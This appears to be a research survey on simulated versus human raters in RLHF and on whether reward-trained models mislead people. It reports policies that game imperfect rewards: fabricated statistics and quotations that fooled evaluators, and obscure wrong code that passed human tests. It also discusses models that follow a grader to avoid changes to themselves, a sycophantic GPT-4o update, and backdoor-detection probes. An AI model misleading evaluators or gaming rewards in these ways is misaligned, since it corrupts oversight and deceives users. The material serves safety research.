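A reader commenting on *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the team's post on the forum LessWrong, suggested that safety training might make a model follow OpenAI's leadership over the grader. This can't be tested on the o3 checkpoints because they had no safety training. The reader also noted that gpt-oss-120b leans towards the grader despite its safety training. Another reader asked whether the method works only because models haven't yet learned to distrust the kind of documents it uses. One of the researchers answered that the method may stop working on more capable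 models, which could notice that the documents are false, and that developers could probably train current models to notice.

The grader gap also can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to get something else, such as avoiding changes to itself. Both follow the grader while its scores affect them. An experimenter could try to separate them with documents saying that the grader still scores every answer but the scores no longer affect training or release. Only the second kind of model would then have less reason to follow the grader. Højmark and colleagues did not run this test, and they deliberately defined reward-seeking to cover both kinds of model.

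## How closely simulated raters match human raters

Programs and language models supplied the feedback in nearly all the training runs described so far. How well the results apply to human raters depends on whether simulated raters give the same labels and make the same mistakes as people, and whether a policy trained on their labels behaves like one trained on human labels.

A match on one of these doesn't guarantee a match on the others. Suppose two raters each agree with the majority verdict of a group of people on 65% of pairs. They always agree with each other if they are wrong on the same pairs, but only 30% of the time if they are never wrong on the same pair. A policy exploits particular mistakes, so training on these two raters' labels could produce different habits. The trained behaviour also depends on what the reward model learns from the labels, so a difference between raters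 can matter with one reward model and not with another.

### Side-by-side runs in 2017 and 2018

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks using 700 comparisons between clips made by people. They trained other agents on 350, 700 or 1,400 comparisons from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true score. Depending on the task, 700 human labels were about as effective as 350 to 700 of the program's labels.

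Human raters did clearly better than simulated ones on one task, which used a four-legged robot called Ant. The instructions asked them to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to be a useful hint for learning to walk. The task's own reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less.

On seven Atari games, agents trained on 5,500 human labels usually did as well as agents trained on the same number of scripted labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as agents trained on 3,300 scripted labels. The researchers suggested three causes: labelling errors, inconsistency between contractors who worked on the same run, and an uneven pace of work that concentrated labels on a few situations. In the driving game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, and the agent trained on their labels beat one trained on the real score.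 In Q\*bert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips are hard to judge.

These comparisons are rough because each human result comes from a single run, while the scripted results are averages of three or five runs. Also, one of the researchers did the labelling for two of the robotics tasks.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) repeated the comparison on nine games, with agents that also learned from an expert's recorded play. Human labels gave better results than scripted ones only in Beamrider, and clearly worse results in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In most of the other games, the results were about equal.

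The contractors did worse partly because they tried to guide the agent. In Pong and Breakout, they favoured hitting the ball over scoring. The reward model learned this preference and sometimes rewarded the agent for dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game, they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score doesn't penalise death. The agent became passive as a result.

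The contractors also mislabelled 5–10% of pairs by accident. The researchers tested scripted raters with random errors at similar rates and found that the errors did little harm in most games but badly hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. A scripted rater that flipped 10% of its labels would therefore have matched the contractors' rate of accidental errors in Pong without teaching the agent to drop the ball.

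### Context that a script misses

A scripted rater's choices can also differ from people's because its reward function leaves out something people can see. In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) compared scripted and human labels on recorded clips of robots that walk, navigate a maze or handle objects. The script chose the clip with the higher total task reward. The researchers, who know robotics well, provided the human labels.

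The researchers measured agreement on each task and describe the disagreement as quite high on all of them. In one pair of maze clips, the simulated rater preferred the robot that was closer to the goal, even though it had flipped over, and the human rater preferred the other. In a walking task, the simulated rater ignored a fall. People could also see when a robot was heading the wrong way. Some of the disagreement came from the written instructions, which told the human raters to mark down a robot that had fallen or turned away from the goal, even if it was closer. Because the two raters applied different standards, a label on which they differ is not necessarily a human mistake.

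Kim's team then trained three kinds of reward model on each set of labels. The simplest scores each moment from the current state alone and adds up the scores, which is also how the script rates a clip. The second also uses earlier moments. The third, the Preference Transformer, also learns which moments matter most. The table gives the average results of policies trained with each reward model, over four datasets per kind of task and eight runs per dataset. Maze and walking scores are scaled so that an expert scores 100, and robot-arm scores are success rates.

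| Reward model | Maze: script | Maze: people | Walking: script | Walking: people | Robot arm: script | Robot arm: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current state only | 26.3 | 20.2 | 79.6 | 62.4 | 77.3 | 72.8 |
| With memory | 39.0 | 24.3 | 85.6 | 71.0 | 73.4 | 68.7 |
| Preference Transformer | 50.0 | 49.4 | 80.1 | 83.7 | 77.6 | 74.7 |

Replacing the script's labels with people's lowered the first two models' scores by 4 to 17 points, but changed the Preference Transformer's average by less than 4 in either direction. Because the effect depended on the reward model, the source of the labels could also change the choice of method. On the walking tasks, an experimenter who tested only with the script's labels would have picked the model with memory, but the Preference Transformer did best with people's labels.

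The averages hide some large differences. On one of the large-maze datasets, the Preference Transformer scored 44.5 with the script's labels and 19.6 with people's. On another, it scored 23.1 with the script's labels and 42.4 with people's.

### Simulated crowdworkers

For language models, the most complete check is *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), which simulated the whole RLHF process and ran the same steps with crowdworkers. The researchers started from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and collected labels on pairs of its responses to 10,000 instructions. The human labels came from 16 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, selected because they agreed with the researchers' own labels more than 70% of the time.

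The simulated labels came from a pool of 13 annotators, each a different prompt given to one of three OpenAI models. The prompts varied in format and examples, and two of them asked the model to prefer long or short responses. To produce training labels, the researchers replaced half of the pool's answers with random ones, which amounts to flipping 25% of all the answers.

Without the coin tosses, the pool of simulated raters matched the majority verdict of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, about as often as another crowdworker did (66%). One GPT-4 prompt reached 68%. With the coin tosses, the pool's expected agreement falls to about 57%.

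But the noisy pool better predicted what happens in training. The researchers optimised policies harder and harder against reward models trained on each set of labels. With both human labels and the noisy pool, the policies' win rate against a reference model rose and then fell, the usual sign of over-optimisation. With a single GPT-4 prompt, which agreed with people more often, the win rate did not fall. An experimenter who relied on that prompt would have concluded that developers can safely optimise for much longer than they can, and that best-of-1024 sampling is much better than PPO, when people's labels and judgments showed the opposite.

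Dubois and colleagues think the difference comes from how consistent the raters were. They measured how often one label differs from the majority of three others from the same rater or group of raters.

| Source of labels | Differs from its own majority |
|---|---|
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 10% |
| Pool of 13 prompts | 26% |
| Crowdworkers | 35% |
| Pool with 25% of labels flipped | 43% |

A reward model can copy a consistent rater closely, which leaves the policy few errors to exploit. Inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model. When the team removed parts of the simulation, over-optimisation was strongest with both the 13 prompts and the flipped labels, and it seemed to be present with flipped labels alone. Flipping 25% of the labels makes them less consistent than people's, so a lower rate would match human consistency better.

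The simulation also ranked systems in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.98. That figure includes systems such as GPT-4 that the team didn't train, for which only the evaluation was simulated. For the six systems the team trained, the correlation was 0.94 because two adjacent systems swapped places. Those two had learned from example answers, not preferences. The evidence that simulated feedback predicts the ranking of training methods therefore comes from the other four methods, which ranked in the same order under both kinds of feedback.

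The match in ranking didn't extend to the quality of the trained policies. The table shows how often crowdworkers preferred each policy's responses to those of the reference model, OpenAI's Davinci003.

| Policy | Win rate judged by people |
|---|---|
| PPO on crowdworkers' labels | 55% |
| PPO on single GPT-4 prompt's labels | 50% |
| Starting model | 44% |
| PPO on noisy pool's labels | 43% |

Dubois and colleagues conclude that a more faithful simulator trains a worse policy. But noise alone can't explain the 43%, because the crowdworkers' labels were also inconsistent, yet they produced the best policy. The simulated raters probably also missed some of what the crowdworkers liked. The policy trained on the crowdworkers' labels may have had an advantage if it learned the tastes of the group that later judged it.

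The two pipelines also needed different KL penalties. After tuning, the team used 0.02 with human labels and 0.002 with simulated ones, partly because the reward models gave scores on different scales. Experiments that compare exploitation under human and simulated raters should therefore match the ratio of the learned bonus to the penalty, not just the penalty.

Crowdworkers and simulated annotators did share one bias, a preference for longer responses, and policies trained on either kind of feedback wrote longer ones. The starting model's responses averaged 278 characters, and best-of-16 sampling raised the average to 570.

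AlpacaFarm used short, single-turn instructions, one starting model, and judges from 2023. It also had no planted feature, so it didn't test whether people and simulated annotators would teach a policy to exploit the same small error.

### Biases that judges and people share

*Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of methods for reducing judge bias, compared people with five language-model judges on the same 30 pairs of responses. One response in each pair used markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. People preferred the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it almost every time.

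The human figure comes from two people, one of them the paper's first author. Its margin of error is about 13 points, so they may have had no preference. Even the upper end of the range, about 70%, is far below the judges' rate. Training a policy on these judges would strongly reward it for adding formatting that people barely care about.

Narrowing the margin of error to 5 points would take about 400 separate comparisons. They would cost about \$120 at the rate Dubois and colleagues paid in 2023, roughly 30 cents each. That is much less than the cost of training, and an experimenter could run the same check for any planted feature.

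Other comparisons are mixed. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites work in which language-model judges penalised expressions of uncertainty and people didn't, so people may not share the hedging bias in Fein's audit. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour long answers more than people do, but that fake references and rich formatting sway both judges and people. The formatting result is hard to reconcile with the 57% above unless the effect depends on the kind of formatting or the task.

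According to *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), human raters can defer to authority, overlook false information and struggle to judge long or complex outputs. If an LLM judge reads long answers more carefully than a person would, a simulation may understate how much a policy can exploit human raters' mistakes.

Scores can also differ in level or spread while the rankings agree. According to *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), earlier studies found that language models grade essays more harshly than people do and penalise small errors that people discount. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), people and a judge rated how socially biased a chatbot's answers were. People's ratings followed the same trend as the judge's but were more compressed, being higher for mild cases and slightly lower for severe ones. This may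 be partly because the people had read only summaries of the answers. If people's scores really are closer together, the rewards learned from them will be too, and a policy will gain less reward from any one feature.

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, offer a way to measure several such differences at once. They assume that people judge responses by a hidden score $Z_{\mathrm{human}}$ and that a judge's score is

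$$Z_{\mathrm{judge}} = a\,Z_{\mathrm{human}} + c_1 x_1 + c_2 x_2 + \dots,$$

where the $x$ terms are features such as length, formatting or sentiment. Each $c$ measures how much more the judge favours that feature than people do. To estimate these numbers, the researchers convert the judge's probabilities for each verdict into scores, and then fit a set of human labels using the scores and the features. Tests on six judges and two public benchmarks revealed systematic gaps, and correcting for them brought the judges closer to people.

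An experimenter could set the size of a planted bonus using $c/a$, which expresses the gap on the scale of human rewards. Suppose $a = 1$ and a judge picks the formatted response in 97% of otherwise equal pairs, while people pick it in 57%. The log-odds are 3.5 and 0.3, so the judge's excess is 3.2. If both picked it 80% of the time, the excess would be zero, even if the formatting was useless. Maia Polo and colleagues argue that corrections should be relative to people. Removing a preference that the judge shares with people would make it a worse stand-in for people.

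There is less evidence about simulated users, such as the customers in the shopping experiments by Liang's team. The team's online study with people also favoured training with hindsight, but it doesn't show that real customers misjudge the same claims as simulated ones do.

### How people differ from a fixed script

Real raters differ from a planted rule in at least five ways, and each could change how strongly a policy exploits an error.

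People vary from one comparison to the next, which should weaken the exploitation of any one preference. If a rater remembers to reward self-praise only half the time, the learned bonus shrinks as much as it would if a program flipped 25% of the labels. But inconsistency also gives the policy accidental errors to exploit. AlpacaFarm is good evidence for the second effect. The first follows from the formulas, but none of the studies here tested it with people.

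*People disagree.* This weakens exploitation when their preferences point in opposite directions, as with AlpacaFarm's two prompts for long and short responses, but not when a minority has a strong preference and everyone else is neutral. If one rater in five always picks the response with self-praise and the others choose at random, that response wins 60% of otherwise equal pairs, a bonus of 0.4. Taking the majority vote of three raters drawn from this group raises the rate to 65% and the bonus to 0.6, though it also widens the gaps that come from real quality. Language models may not reproduce this variety well. Work cited in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found highly correlated errors across more than 350 models, even from different developers, so a pool of model judges may share mistakes that a group of people would not.

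*Human raters tire, and their working conditions can affect them.* If a tired rater guesses, this adds random noise, which weakens a fixed preference. If the rater instead stops reading closely and picks the longer or friendlier answer, this adds a new preference, which the policy can exploit. None of the training studies described here tracked raters' errors over a working session, so it is unclear which is more common.

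Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a version of the second possibility. They suggest that raters under sustained stress, for example from reading distressing material, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation. Suppose a fraction $f$ of labels comes from raters in this state, and that the state raises the chance of choosing the validating answer by $\delta$. The overall preference then becomes

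$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta,$$

where $p_0$ is the preference without the effect. With their illustrative values of $f = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.15$, an even preference of 50% becomes 53%, which gives a learned bonus of 0.12. With $\beta = 0.1$, this would raise a feature from 10% of responses to 27%.

As with any fixed preference, more labels wouldn't remove the shift. Shared conditions would also make the shift harder to detect. For example, if 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within a group is 0.1, their labels carry about as much information as those of 48 independent raters.

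The proposal has no rater data, and its parameters are invented for illustration. The evidence that raters suffer strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, with little from preference ranking. The planned pilot would measure emotional language in three public versions of one model, Tulu 3. It couldn't confirm the cause, because GPT-4o supplied the preference ratings for the newly generated comparisons in that model's training. The most direct test would check whether raters' preference for validating answers grows with the amount of distressing material they have seen, but it would require records that companies keep private.

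*People learn during the task.* Their standards may rise as the policy improves, so a trick that won comparisons early may stop winning once it is common. They may also develop ideas about how to steer the policy. This helped in the 2017 Enduro run, where rewarding any progress taught the agent to pass cars, and it hurt in the 2018 Pong run, where rewarding hits taught it to drop the ball. Ibarz and colleagues found that annotators preferred clips where the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. These labels trapped it in repetitive behaviour instead of encouraging exploration. Learning can therefore reduce exploitation of one error and create another, and these single runs don't show which effect is larger.

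*People can notice exploitation.* This should weaken it if they see the policy's new outputs during training. The best-known evidence again comes from Ibarz and colleagues, who froze a reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent against it. The agent found loopholes in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, and its predicted reward rose sharply while its game score collapsed. Exploitation didn't persist when the reward model received fresh labels throughout training.

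In most of these experiments, the labels came from a program that read the true score. The result shows that fresh, correct labels close loopholes, but not that people would recognise a loophole. The people who rated the grasping robot were fooled until the researchers changed the scene.

Even an alert rater needs pairs in which only one response shows the feature. If the feature appears in half of all responses, 50% of random pairs differ in this way. At a rate of 94%, 11% do, and at 99.9%, only 0.2% do. A rater who notices the feature late can therefore do little by choosing between the policy's own responses, a difficulty Hahm's team met in their repeated rounds of feedback. Adding responses from the starting model would again give raters pairs that differ in the feature.

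An experimenter could test whether people notice the planted feature as it becomes more common by asking them to rate batches in which it appears in 10%, 50% and 90% of responses, with matched pairs mixed into each batch. If the preference for the feature falls as it becomes more common, a fixed simulated rater overstates the exploitation that developers would see when they collect labels throughout training. If the preference stays the same, seeing the feature often doesn't protect against exploitation. The test should use different people for each batch, or vary the order, so that tiredness isn't mistaken for noticing.

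## Whether trained models mislead real people

When a policy is trained on an automatic reward, no person judges its answers during training, so a trick that raises the reward may still fail on people. One summarisation model learned to score well on a word-overlap measure by writing barely readable summaries that any reader would have rejected. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether subtler tricks also work on people. They trained policies on imperfect rewards and then had people spend about 150 hours judging the answers.

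### Two tasks and three rewards

The researchers chose tasks that could be scored for correctness without relying on the human judges. For question answering they used QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens. They cut each question to two options, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, picked an option and argued for it. For programming they used APPS, a set of coding problems with an average of 34 tests each. A second policy, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, wrote the programs, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

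Each policy first learned from example answers and then trained with PPO on one of these rewards.

1. A task-specific reward model for question answering. It predicted the verdicts that people in an earlier study had given on answers with arguments, without a time limit.
2. A general reward model for question answering. It learned from about 38,700 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two models' answers.
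3. A simple check for programming. A program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests, meaning those that the starting model's programs passed most often.

The programming check imitates human evaluators. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The check's verdicts correlated with theirs at 0.59, and the evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other at 0.63. The full set of tests, which gives the true score, correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at only 0.49.

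For the final judgments, the team hired 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork and 10 students with Python experience. The question-answering evaluators had three minutes and could read the passage. The programming evaluators had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. No evaluator knew which model had written an answer, and none judged the same question twice. Correct verdicts earned higher pay. Evaluators stated their confidence that the answer was right, and the team counted anything above 50% as approval.

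### What the evaluators got wrong

Training made people approve more answers but barely changed how many were correct. The table gives rates before and after training.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
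| Wrong answers approved | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The last row gives the false-positive rate, which the team calculated on questions that both the starting model and the trained model got wrong. The rate rose by 24.1 points with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points in programming.

The 58.5% error rate is worse than tossing a coin, partly because evaluators who were unsure about a correct answer were counted as rejecting it. The evaluators were also at a disadvantage because a 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read.

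The trained question-answering policies were better than the starting model at inventing or selecting convincing evidence, and they contradicted themselves less. In one case, a policy made up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and the evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. The trained programming policy's incorrect programs often passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while the starting model's incorrect programs typically failed the first. The trained policy's incorrect programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complex branching.

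### The checks on people and on the reward

Wen and colleagues checked whether a few gullible evaluators could explain the result. Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward (p = 0.003), 76% with the general one (p = 0.003) and 90% in programming (p = 0.049). The programming result is borderline because only ten people judged programs.

Evaluators did not try less hard when judging the trained model's work. On questions, they used the full three minutes for both models. On programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety.

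A third check replaced the imperfect reward with the true score. Correctness then rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false-positive rate increased much less than before. The imperfect rewards therefore caused most of the effect, but this control doesn't show which imperfection was responsible, because a reward that copies people's ordinary mistakes and a reward that lacks essential information would both give worse results than the true score.

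### Missing passages and truncated prompts

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that the original study's rewards lacked essential information. While preparing to extend the study with AI feedback, they reran the question-answering experiment with the general reward. The reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly, reproducing the automatically measured part of the result. But the trained policy chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The published starting model already answered B 88.5% of the time.

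They traced this to the code. In both question-answering experiments, the reward model received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but not the passage. It could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage. The task-specific model had also learned to score arguments without the passage.

The policy was missing most of the passage too, because the code cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. The critics had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged that 86–88% of the shortened ones didn't contain enough information to settle the question. A policy that answered the remaining questions perfectly and guessed on the others would be right about 56% of the time. Accuracy was about 52% before training and 50% after it, so honest answering could have added only a few points.

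Under these conditions, the policy received no penalty for inventing a quotation. The judges in the earlier study, whose verdicts trained the task-specific reward model, didn't have the whole passage either, but they had a tool that marked which quotations were genuine. Wen's team did not include such a tool in its reward, which may explain why its policies became so good at fabricating evidence.

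The programming experiment had a milder version of the problem. The code limited prompts to 384 tokens, which cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions. It also limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, one of the features that made the trained policy's mistakes hard to find. The critics did not rerun this experiment. In a December 2025 version of their critique on the forum LessWrong, they said they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the programming result.

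### The corrected run

Chandna and colleagues then changed three things in the question-answering experiment with the general reward. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer inputs, and had the policy reason before answering. They also rewrote the reward model's prompt to resemble the earlier study's prompt, including its marks for genuine quotations.

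The effect disappeared. The reward still rose, but accuracy rose with it, from 49% to 72%.

A second run by the critics shows that the missing text doesn't explain all of the reward hacking, although their summary says it does. They kept the new model and prompts but restored the original flaws, removing the passage from the reward model and shortening it for the policy. Accuracy stayed near chance, so the full passage accounts for most of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the new model or the prompts must also have made a difference. The critics did not test the two separately. They also didn't give Llama 2 the longer passages, because it can't accept inputs that long.

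The critics count a run as reward hacking only if the true score falls. The strict definition of exploitation doesn't require a fall, so the second run may still contain some exploitation. They ran no human evaluation, and they tested only one of the three settings because each run took about three days on eight high-end GPUs. Their work is good evidence that the published effect depends on details of the set-up, but it doesn't show that a policy trained with the full passage would leave people's judgment unharmed, because nobody has asked people to judge that policy's answers.

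### The reply and the caveat

Wen's team replied in the December 2025 version that the flaws were part of the design. It argued that real evaluators can't check a long article in a few minutes, so a reward model without the article simulates them fairly. It added that many training frameworks truncate text and that many companies, unlike the leading laboratories, can't afford long inputs. The team also said it never prompted or trained a model to deceive, or explicitly rewarded deception. It still describes the behaviour as unintended, but accepts that intention is a matter of degree.

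The point about evaluators has some force, since people who have three minutes to judge an answer about a 5,000-token passage are limited too. It is a weaker defence of shortening the policy's own input, because a rater's lack of time is no reason to withhold the passage from the model that has to answer. Without the passage, the model has almost no way to earn more reward except persuasion. The critics also point out that the paper mentions neither choice and describes its training as a standard pipeline.

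The critics agree that, in theory, training on human feedback clearly creates an incentive to mislead people. They say released products have misled people as a result, although there the feedback came from users, not hired annotators. Lambert gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which affirmed a user who felt like both a "god" and a "prophet" after an update in April 2025. The disagreement is about how much ordinary training with annotators leads models to mislead people, and Wen's figures probably overstate this for question answering.

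### An unnoticed flaw works like a planted one

Wen's team distinguished its work from studies that induce misleading behaviour on purpose, for example with rewards designed to be exploited. But the policy trains on the same rewards whether or not the error was intentional. Leaving the passage out of the reward model's input has the same effect as deliberately restricting what the model sees. The theory of raters with partial views already predicts that a policy may gain by making bad work look good.

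When a flaw goes unnoticed, the experiment has no unbiased arm for comparison, so readers may attribute the result to ordinary training. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), for example, calls the study a "powerful, real-world demonstration" of the effects of a misspecified reward. It repeats the 9.4-point rise in approval and reports a 1.8-point fall in the true score.

The study still has a useful result if it is read as an experiment with a restricted view. Policies trained on a reward that couldn't check their answers also became more convincing to people who had a short time to check them. What the policies learned from the reward therefore worked on people who had taken no part in the training. The programming result is similar and has fewer known problems. Its reward was designed to copy a human weakness, testing only simple cases, and the trained policy exploited that weakness in real evaluators.

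The dispute also affects the study's last experiment, on detection. Wen's team used a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. A similar probe had scored 99.3% at detecting flawed code from a model with a deliberately planted backdoor, where guessing scores 50%. On Wen's trained policy, the probe did little better than guessing. The team concluded that a detector tested only on planted behaviour may miss behaviour that arises in training. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), which calls Wen's work the closest prior result to its own, cautions that a probe's failure in a new setting shows that the probe doesn't transfer, but doesn't show that the model lacks an internal signal.

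### Studies that come close

To test transfer directly, researchers would train one policy on human feedback with a measured error and another on feedback with a simulated copy of that error, then have people judge both. No published study seems to have done this as of early October 2026, but several have done parts of it.

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) trained a "sneaky" model to write wrong solutions that would convince a smaller checker model. Over successive rounds, the flaws became more localised, and human contractors with limited time found them harder to spot. So training a model to fool another model can produce errors that also fool people. But this training deliberately rewarded convincing wrong answers, which ordinary training isn't designed to do.

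Other studies make the needed training comparison but have no human raters. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained one policy with a weak judge, which agreed with the study's reference panel on 76–82% of verdicts, and another with a strong judge, which agreed on 92%. The panel's scores for the first policy peaked at step 200 and then declined, while its scores for the second were still rising at the end of training.

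*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF more than 80% of responses got the top rating from evaluators, up 48% from the baseline. In its shopping test, unverified claims, vague wording and misleading uses of true statements all became more common. Similarly, in shopping experiments by Liang and colleagues, satisfaction rose while the customer's true outcome got worse. Neither study compares human and simulated sources of the same error.

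### A protocol for a direct test

Invented quotations would be a suitable error for such a test because a program can detect them by searching the passage for the quoted words, they may sway people, and Wen's starting models already produced them. The task could again be reading questions with two options, this time with the whole passage in every input.

1. Measure the error in people. Show raters the same argument with and without an invented quotation, under the time limit that they will have later. Suppose they prefer the version with the quotation 62% of the time, a bonus of 0.5 under the Bradley-Terry rule. Also measure how often they prefer a right answer to a wrong one. If they do so 73% of the time, being right is worth 1.0.

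2. Build the simulated rater from these numbers. It scores each answer as 1.0 if correct, plus 0.5 if it contains an invented quotation, and draws its preferences by the same rule. Check it against human verdicts on pairs that played no part in the measurement.

3. Train three arms from one starting model, with the same prompts and number of comparisons. One uses human labels, one uses the simulated rater, and the clean arm uses the simulated rater without the bonus. The ratio of learned bonus to KL penalty should match in the first two arms, as the AlpacaFarm results suggest. A fourth arm, in which people have a tool that marks false quotations, would show how much of the human arm's behaviour comes from this error and how much from others.

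4. Inspect the inputs before training. Save the exact text that the policy, the raters and the reward model receive after any truncation, and check that a capable reader can answer the questions from it. Then count how often the starting model picks each letter. These two checks would have exposed the main problems in Wen's question-answering runs.

5. Have new people judge the results without knowing which arm an answer came from. Each person should see any question only once and judge right and wrong answers from every arm. Report approval of right and wrong answers separately. If both rise by the same amount, the policy has become more persuasive in general. If approval rises only for wrong answers, it has become better at hiding mistakes. Count "not sure" as its own category.

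6. Write down the main measure, the smallest difference that matters and the meaning of a null result before seeing any data. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a preregistered study of automatic checks that pass wrong answers, offers a useful safeguard. Its software could not compute the main totals until the human author had signed the specification.

### How many judgments it takes

Suppose people approve 41% of wrong answers from the clean arm, the rate for Wen's starting model in the task-specific setting. The experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 51% at the usual 5% significance level. The number of wrong answers needed in each arm is

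$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.41 \times 0.59 + 0.51 \times 0.49)}{0.10^2} \approx 386.$$

This assumes that all verdicts are independent. If each person judges 20 wrong answers and the correlation between their verdicts is 0.05 (an assumed value), the number of wrong-answer judgments needed per arm grows by a factor of $1 + 19 \times 0.05 = 1.95$, to about 750. Including an equal number of right answers brings the total to about 1,500 judgments per arm.

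Three arms and the starting model then need 6,000 judgments. At three minutes each, they would take 300 hours, twice the human work in Wen's study. At Wen's rates of \$1.50 to \$3 per judgment, they would cost \$9,000 to \$18,000. Wen's team had about 100 matched wrong answers per model in each setting. With one person judging each answer, a study of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more.

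Showing that the human and simulated arms match takes slightly more data than showing that they differ, because failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none. If the true difference is zero, the experimenter needs about 430 independent verdicts per arm, instead of 386, to conclude that the arms differ by less than 10 points.

These figures also exclude variation between seeds. Suppose the approval rate for wrong answers varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points. With five runs per arm and the same total number of judgments, the chance of detecting the 10-point rise falls from 80% to about 55%. Ten runs per arm and twice as many judgments raise it above 80%. Repeating the human arm costs more because each run needs fresh labels.

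The experimenter should compare how often invented quotations appear, and how often people approve wrong answers, with the same rates in the clean arm. The table lists the main patterns.

| Invented quotations | Approval of wrong answers | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Rise equally in the human and simulated arms | Rises equally in both | The simulated error is a good substitute for the human one |
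| Rise mainly in the simulated arm | Rises mainly in the simulated arm | People are less consistent than the program, or they notice the trick during training |
| Rise equally in both | Rises more in the human arm | Human labels also reward other habits that mislead people |
| Rise equally in both | Rises in neither | The policy exploits the reward, but the new evaluators are not fooled |
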